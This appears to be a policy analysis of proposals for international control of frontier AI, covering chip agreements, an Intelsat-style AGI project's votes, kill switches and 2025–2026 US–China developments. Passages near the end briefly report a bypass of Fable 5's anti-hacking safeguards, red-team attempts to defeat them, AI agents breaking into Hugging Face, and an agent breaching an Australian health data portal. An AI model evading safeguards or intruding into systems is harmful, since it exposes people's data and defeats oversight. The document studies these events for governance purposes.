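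The certification scheme would use trade restrictions to enforce its standards. Certified countries would refuse to import goods that depended on AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling specialised chips to those countries. A country might have to write these penalties into its own law to keep its certificate. International sanctions often fail because each government waits for the others to act, but under this rule governments would have to coordinate to avoid enforcing the standards.

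The board would include technical experts, civil society groups, and governments both with and without leading AI companies. Trager and colleagues want decision procedures that respect both groups of countries and keep any country from using the organisation for unrelated political ends.

The same standards would apply to the United States as to everyone else, so the plan formally meets Ruggie's definition. The board seems less likely to enforce them against the United States, however. If it withdrew the American certificate, the other members would have to stop importing anything that depended on American AI, and they might suffer more than the United States did. The plan also covers only civilian AI, so a government could exempt a training run by placing it under its armed forces or intelligence services. Every country could do this, but it would be most useful to the United States and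 China.

Trager and colleagues prefer national regulators partly because foreign inspectors might steal companies' secrets. This protects the companies but leaves most of the information with the government under review. *Local detours on a narrow path* adds that national regulators can lack the independence or power to uphold national law, let alone a treaty. It cites China's civil nuclear industry, where Chinese regulators work alongside IAEA inspectors, as an encouraging precedent. But China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, chose which civilian sites to open, whereas a frontier AI overseer would need access to the facilities that a government most wants to keep closed.

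### An agency that controls access to chips

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency whose inspectors would examine companies and data centres directly. The agency would grow slowly. National safety institutes would first test models together and agree on standards, then the agency would check whether companies were keeping their published commitments. Data-centre inspections would come last. Belfield points out that the IAEA took thirteen years to agree on its model inspection agreement. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might check only randomly chosen racks of chips for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment.

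Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would not export large quantities of the best AI chips to any country that broke the agency's rules, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts nuclear exports to countries without IAEA safeguards. Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive items on the nuclear suppliers' list, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a country could not rely on a stockpile for long.

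Critics have said that governments disagree about the risks of AI, that software is too intangible to inspect, and that the IAEA has failed. Belfield replies that the leading governments already treat frontier AI as a possible security threat, and that testing will produce evidence about how serious it is. He adds that training a model takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity, even if the finished model is intangible. He also cites assessments that the IAEA has been remarkably successful, but its success has mostly been in countries without nuclear weapons, so it supports his case less than it seems to.

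The penalty is similarly biased in favor of the United States. A country that imports all its chips would have good reason to obey, but the United States designs many of the best chips and is one of the suppliers. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could in principle stop their companies from supplying American firms, but Taiwan would then be threatening the country it relies on for protection against China.

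Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. He cites general hostility between the United States and China, Chinese anger over American export controls, and Western fears of espionage. He argues that the chips agreement would at least let China regain access to chips by accepting checks. Chinese officials may disagree. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) reports a warning from an account linked to Chinese state television that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. An allied agency that rationed chips would closely resemble CoCom, which Belfield lists among the precedents.

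### Building with the United States, or without it

Belfield's last proposal is a project in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would train frontier models together. He compares it with the American-led F-35 fighter programme, which partners joined at three levels depending partly on how much they paid. Using his own judgement rather than measurements, he ranks the allied project against a private one and a purely American one on seven qualities. It comes first on five, including legitimacy and safety, second on security and last on feasibility.

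Allies could bargain with Dutch and Asian chip equipment, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity in Canada, France and Scandinavia. If the United States excluded them, they could keep these resources for a project of their own. But Belfield doubts that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which are among the allies with the most to withhold, could do this while they depended on American defence.

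In a memo published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis and colleagues, a group of 29, argue that "bridge powers" should build AI together without the United States or China. Bridge powers are countries with substantial AI talent and infrastructure that could not keep up with the leaders alone. The partners would share a few central facilities and divide the costs and benefits. Appointed managers would be free to act quickly under government oversight. The memo leaves the voting rule to the founding members.

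By the memo's figures for October 2025, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while the other six G7 countries together had 79,000. Abecassis and colleagues argue that the partnership still need not match American spending. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier with less money. They expect a leading training run to cost $6.6 billion by 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, which a group of rich countries could afford. They acknowledge that others give much higher figures. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had expected runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, while their own projection for that year was about $1.1 billion.

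They also count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as having ties outside the United States and China. The 87 include people born elsewhere who may have spent their careers in California, so the figure shows how many researchers the partnership could try to recruit, not how many would join.

The partnership could be more multilateral than any American-led project, because no member would dominate it to the same degree. But according to the memo's notes, access to computing power means, in practice, access to American chips. The United States could therefore stop the project without having a vote, by refusing export licences as it did to foreign buyers of American components during the Cold War. The partnership also would not oversee anyone else. At best, a competitive model would strengthen its members' position in negotiating rules with the United States and China.

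### Placing advanced training under one authority

Other proposals would take advanced AI training away from individual countries. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a ban on everyone else. The proposal resembles Baruch's atomic authority. Its designers set aside the question of whether governments would agree to it.

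Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt dangerous advances until development can proceed safely. The coalition would limit the compute used for training, track chips and restrict dangerous research, but people would keep access to existing AI. They put verification at the centre of the agreement because they assume the parties do not trust one another.

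Unlike Belfield's allied agency, this plan would bind both leading states. It would also need the consent of both, and neither could easily be replaced. Smaller members might have little influence over terms that Washington and Beijing had already settled, as happened when the United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Official talks are a long way from such a deal. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected them to produce at most a way of reporting dangerous incidents.

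### The votes in "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill gives specific vote shares in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. His project would hire one or more companies to build it. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, and the draft treaty would require the project's permission for training above 10²⁷ operations. Countries that respected the limit would be "in good standing" and share in the profits, while the project would cut others off from AI-related trade.

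MacAskill suggests nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. He leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 percent together. Countries in good standing would share 10 percent. The remaining 23 percent would go on sale in stages to governments, companies and individuals, but only governments would have votes.

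Most decisions need a simple majority of votes, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). MacAskill does not settle which shares count, so it is unclear how much the two-thirds vote limits the United States.

| Shares that carry votes | Total | Two-thirds | American votes | Votes needed from others |
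|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 67 | 44.7 | 52 | None |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77 | 51.3 | 52 | None |
| Founders and buyers, if governments buy the whole 23 percent | 90 | 60.0 | 52 | 8.0 |
| All equity | 100 | 66.7 | 52 | 14.7 |

The United States would have two-thirds of the votes by itself unless more than 78 percent of the equity carried votes. At the start, before anyone has bought shares, at most 77 percent would carry votes. The voting requirement would therefore restrain the United States least in the early years, when the project might make its most important choices. Companies could also buy much of the remaining 23 percent, which would keep the voting total low.

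It is unclear whether countries in good standing would get votes for their 10 percent of the equity. Votes are supposed to follow equity, but the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and many of these countries would not be members. Only countries with more than 1 percent of the investment would have board seats. A small founder such as New Zealand might fall below that, and MacAskill does not explain how it would then give or refuse its agreement.

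If all the equity counted, the United States would need almost every other founder or some support from outside the group. With five average founders it would have 61.4 votes, about five too few. All nine founders together would have 67, just enough to pass a decision even if everyone else opposed it.

The second requirement does more to protect the allies. To pass a major decision, the United States would need the support of at least five of its eight partners. Any four could block it regardless of their equity, so New Zealand's refusal would count as much as Japan's. The partners could not pass anything without the United States, because all the other shareholders together would have only 48 percent.

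But the draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix omits this second requirement and requires only two-thirds of the votes. If that is the rule, then in the first two rows of the table the United States could make every decision alone, including amending the treaty. The real Intelsat avoided this problem by requiring 12.5 votes more than the largest member's share. MacAskill could fix his draft by borrowing that rule or restoring the founders' rule.

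The draft's list of major decisions includes choosing the company, limiting what values the AI may have, deploying a model and releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Starting or pausing a training run is not on the list, though a general policy on scaling up safely would need two-thirds of the votes. The draft also does not specify whether "deploying" covers use inside the project. If internal use is not covered, the United States could decide alone to use a new model to help design its successor.

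Enforcement is on the list, which gives the United States a veto over any penalty against itself. The training limit is a general rule and would cover American companies, so the plan passes part of Ruggie's test. It is weaker at binding the strongest member in practice, and less demanding here than the Western European Union's rule on arms violations, which gave the accused member no veto.

### Kill switches and divided weights

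MacAskill takes seriously the risk that the United States could build AGI with its partners and then seize it. Half the project's data centres would be on American soil. He proposes kill switches that the leaders of all the founding countries could use, and dividing the encrypted weights among the nine founders so that six would have to agree to decrypt them.

How well a kill switch works depends on where it is. American troops could disconnect a switch in the building. They would have more trouble with one built into the chips, such as Belfield's idea of an extra processor that slows or stops a chip unless it keeps receiving signed approval from outside. Such features need more development. MacAskill also does not say whether one government could use the switch alone. If one could, every founder would have a veto over the whole project, including the everyday decisions the plan leaves to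 the United States. If several had to agree, the Americans might finish the seizure before they did.

The allies would also have to be willing to use the switch. Japan and South Korea depend on American protection, and the United States might dissuade them from using it by threatening to withdraw troops.

Dividing the weights would protect a stored copy, because a government with fewer than six parts could not read it. But a computer needs usable weights to run a model, and a project that used its models every day would be running them in American data centres. The split would therefore protect the model only if the hardware also kept the weights secret from the people who control those data centres. MacAskill proposes the split only "if technically feasible".

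Even if both safeguards worked, the United States could train the model again, because American companies would still have their own data centres and American engineers would remember how they had trained it. Retraining would be slow and very expensive, so the safeguards would give the allies a chance to respond to a seizure, but they probably could not prevent one by a determined government.

### Speed, security and the American interest

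Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) would give other countries a say over only a few decisions so that the project could act quickly and appeal to Washington. MacAskill concedes that an international project could be more bureaucratic than a national one and could fall behind competitors. He wants to offset this with training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. That would bring AGI sooner, which he accepts in return for a lead large enough to let the project slow down at dangerous moments. His argument depends on the project slowing down once it was ahead, a decision his voting rules would leave largely to the United States.

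He also admits that more countries mean more people who could leak or steal the weights. He chose the founding countries partly to reduce this risk, since the five English-speaking ones already share intelligence. Belfield makes a similar concession by ranking a purely national project first for security.

On feasibility, MacAskill argues that the United States would gain money, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips while keeping control of most decisions. Its partners could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment, close their markets or build a rival. He thinks these threats need not be very credible, because the partners would be asking for so little. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that Washington would never agree, but asking for so little also limits what the partners could win. He expects governments to go further if they come to believe AI is about to improve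 extremely fast, though he thinks American leaders probably will not believe this. Forethought calls the series work in progress and does not plan to pursue it further, and MacAskill expects many of his details to be wrong.

The draft treaty is temporary, and members would agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's partners won better terms when they renegotiated in 1971, partly because Europe expected to build its own satellites. But Forethought's series considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become something like a world government, in which case the treaty's other members would be renegotiating when they had the least to offer.

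### Open investment instead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that a new intergovernmental body is needed. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he suggests that private companies should develop AGI under government safety regulation, and that people and institutions anywhere should be free to buy shares in them. Foreigners would then profit from the companies' success and have less reason to race or sabotage the leader. The arrangement would rely on existing company law and property rights, which investors understand, so nobody would have to negotiate a treaty during a crisis.

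This proposal is probably the easiest to begin, since several of the companies involved already have foreign investors, but it offers much less control. Shareholders can elect directors and collect dividends, but they cannot inspect a rival's data centre or overrule the government of the country where the company operates. The proposal is not multilateral in Ruggie's terms, because it binds no government. France's treatment of the American-owned Dresser France in the 1982 pipeline dispute showed how little control foreign ownership may give when governments disagree.

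## How governments are handling frontier AI, 2025–2026

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but had not agreed to limit training or let anyone inspect it. Other governments take part in a UN scientific panel and a network of testing institutes. Their access to the leading American models still depends on American companies and, as an order in June 2026 showed, on the US Commerce Department.

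### A warning channel between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a formal dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 (South China Morning Post, 2026). In September Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed a system for reporting AI incidents, and the two presidents adopted the idea at a summit in Washington a few days later. They also scheduled a round of the dialogue for November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) says the summit produced "no major breakthroughs".

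Neither government explained at the time what counted as an incident or which agency would use the channel, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then need a threshold for telling each other. He thought one likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that broke into a website in the other country but damaged nothing would meet Triolo's test but not Chan's. Under either test, the country where the incident began would decide what to disclose, and the other would have no right to check.

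Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterwards he said the United States was too far ahead to share its advances, and that he and Xi had spent little time on AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks these results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

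In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Trump and Xi met nine days later in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The AI agreement that Bessent announced afterwards was about weapons. He said both leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that "no major military operation" should begin without a human, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A ship's gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile would break the first rule but probably not the second.

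VOA reported later that month that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, so no text settles which version applies. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions an "action plan" for relations in general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from another state outlet, quotes Xi as describing permanent human control of AI as a goal the two countries should work towards. Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed in writing in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which is much narrower than the agreement Bessent described.

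### American rules for other countries

Trump told APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The White House accord of 29 September with leading AI companies is voluntary, so other governments cannot enforce it.

His administration does regulate what foreigners can buy. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can get with a licence is the H200, a second-tier product. On 16 November the Commerce Department also restricted China's use of chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Data-centre operators in third countries may now have to turn away Chinese customers to comply with American law.

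The United States needs help with its chip export controls because foreign companies make some of the essential equipment. It restricted China's access to chip-making tools in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands adopted their own restrictions the following year under American pressure. The three governments have no equivalent of CoCom, where an American company needed every member's consent to sell an embargoed computer. When Trump allowed H200 sales to China, the Dutch and Japanese governments had no vote, although they were still restricting their own companies' exports.

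### The suspension of Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026 the American company Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had gone on general release that week. Mythos 5, which few organisations could access, is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order covering foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, including Americans, to ensure it complied. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

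Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around the safeguards meant to stop people from using Fable for hacking. The company said the method had exposed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem. It also said the letter gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders could not judge which side was right.

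National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the US order on these models the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Earlier American controls had covered chips and tools. As Anthropic described it, the order treated British and Chinese officials the same way. It was therefore not an attempt to preserve allies' access while excluding rivals, and it gave allies no say.

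In late June the government let selected American companies and government agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the export controls on both Mythos and Fable, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned to general use from 1 July. Mythos returned only for a vetted group of American organisations, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), which cites a trade publication.

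The episode is good evidence that the United States can cut off its allies, but weaker evidence that it would do so for long. The shutdown lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. It also hurt American customers and an American company, which negotiated with the administration to end it. Foreign users benefited from this domestic pressure, but they could not count on it a second time, because the partial return of Mythos showed that Washington could restore service to Americans first.

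A longer suspension would have hurt the United States. Critics complained that even this one gave Chinese developers of open models time to catch up. A foreign customer who loses an American model can turn to a Chinese one, though it may be less capable. The Soviet news agency Tass similarly turned to a French computer maker in 1978.

### Bodies that study and test AI

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and assess existing research on civilian AI. Their reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. The assembly approved the members in February 2026 over American objections. In this small case, other governments could act without the United States because the panel needs nothing from American companies except what they publish.

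The international network of AI safety institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, but not China. Its members compare methods and test models together. They have more technical knowledge than the UN bodies but no authority over developers.

| Body | Who decides | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | Each government, about its own disclosures | Nothing |
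| UN scientific panel | Its 40 experts | Nothing |
| UN Global Dialogue | Governments discuss, without binding decisions | Nothing |
| Network of AI safety institutes | The member institutes, by agreement | Models that developers make available |
| British AI Security Institute | The British government | Models that developers make available |
| European Commission, under the EU's AI Act | The Commission | General-purpose models on the EU market |

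Britain's AI Security Institute has the closest working contact with American developers of any foreign body in the table. It was one of several groups that tried to defeat Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the model's launch. Its staff work for the British government, so it avoids UNSCOM's problem of inspectors on loan from the leading state. But no British law entitles it to see a model, and its access depends on agreements with the companies. The June order, as Anthropic described it, would also have covered the institute's testers, who could have lost access to Fable while keeping their jobs, budget and methods.

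The European Union has stronger formal powers. Its AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The Act scheduled these powers to begin in August 2026. They depend mainly on companies wanting to sell in Europe. A developer can keep a model off the European market, and the Commission would find it much harder to regulate a model used only inside an American laboratory. Commission staff are foreign nationals too, so an order like the one in June could forbid a company from giving them the access that European law requires.

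China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. In November 2025 Xi said the organisation could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Neither purpose requires inspectors. China announced AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026). Xi offered developing countries help with open-source AI and said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Countries that joined might get better access to AI than Washington offers them, but they could come to depend on Chinese models and goodwill instead. They would gain independence only if they could run and modify the models without Chinese help, which is easier if the models are open.

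### Do the allies have anything to bargain with?

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, written before the June suspension, Leicht argues that the United States no longer offers allies the kind of bargain that produced NATO and Intelsat. In the Cold War it wanted to lead a group of willing partners and would make concessions to keep them. Now, he writes, it will not make even fairly minor concessions for marginal help. It can regulate its AI companies through domestic law, so it needs little from others on AI policy. He expects tough bilateral deals instead, and thinks that "middle powers", countries outside the top rank in AI, have neither leverage nor better expertise to negotiate with.

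Leicht's best example of passivity is how governments responded to American export controls on chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a system that sorted countries into three tiers and let only the first import the best American chips without limits. EU member states were split between tiers. Leicht expected any government that understood the stakes to respond with threats, counter-offers and urgent meetings, but he saw very little of this. He somewhat overstates the passivity, since the European Commission objected publicly. The Trump administration dropped the system in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

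He is less convincing about leverage. His own list of things Washington might want from other countries includes manufacturing, intelligence, military bases and help with export controls. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. American developers could not replace either company for years.

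China has shown how a supplier can use such a position. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals needed for many electronic products. At the September summit, the White House was still trying to return shipments to "appropriate levels". The Dutch and Taiwanese governments would find this harder to copy, because a threat to stop supplying American firms would be hard to believe. Their companies earn much of their money from chips for American customers, ASML's machines contain American parts, and both governments rely on the United States for military protection.

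Allies could more realistically threaten not to join new restrictions on China. Refusing does the ally little harm, earns its companies money and weakens a policy that Washington cares about. The United States sought Dutch and Japanese cooperation in 2023 because its restrictions would have been weaker without it. Both governments cooperated but gained no say in which chips Nvidia could sell to China and no right to examine American models. Leicht is probably right about what Washington has been willing to offer, but the allies have also asked for little in return for cooperation that Washington needed.

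AI incidents could change what governments ask for. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A government in that position has victims at home, can use its own courts, and can make market access depend on answers from the company. Its voters may also care about their medical records even if they ignored a debate about training thresholds.

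Leicht expects international agreements on AI to be narrow responses to events that leaders can no longer ignore, and he compares them to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. He wants AI policy researchers to prepare narrow, separable proposals now, so that officials can adopt them in a crisis. The incident channel partly fits his prediction, since two leaders agreed on it within months of the Hugging Face attack. But it connects only Washington and Beijing. If an American AI agent broke into another Australian database, the September agreement would not oblige the United States to tell Australia.
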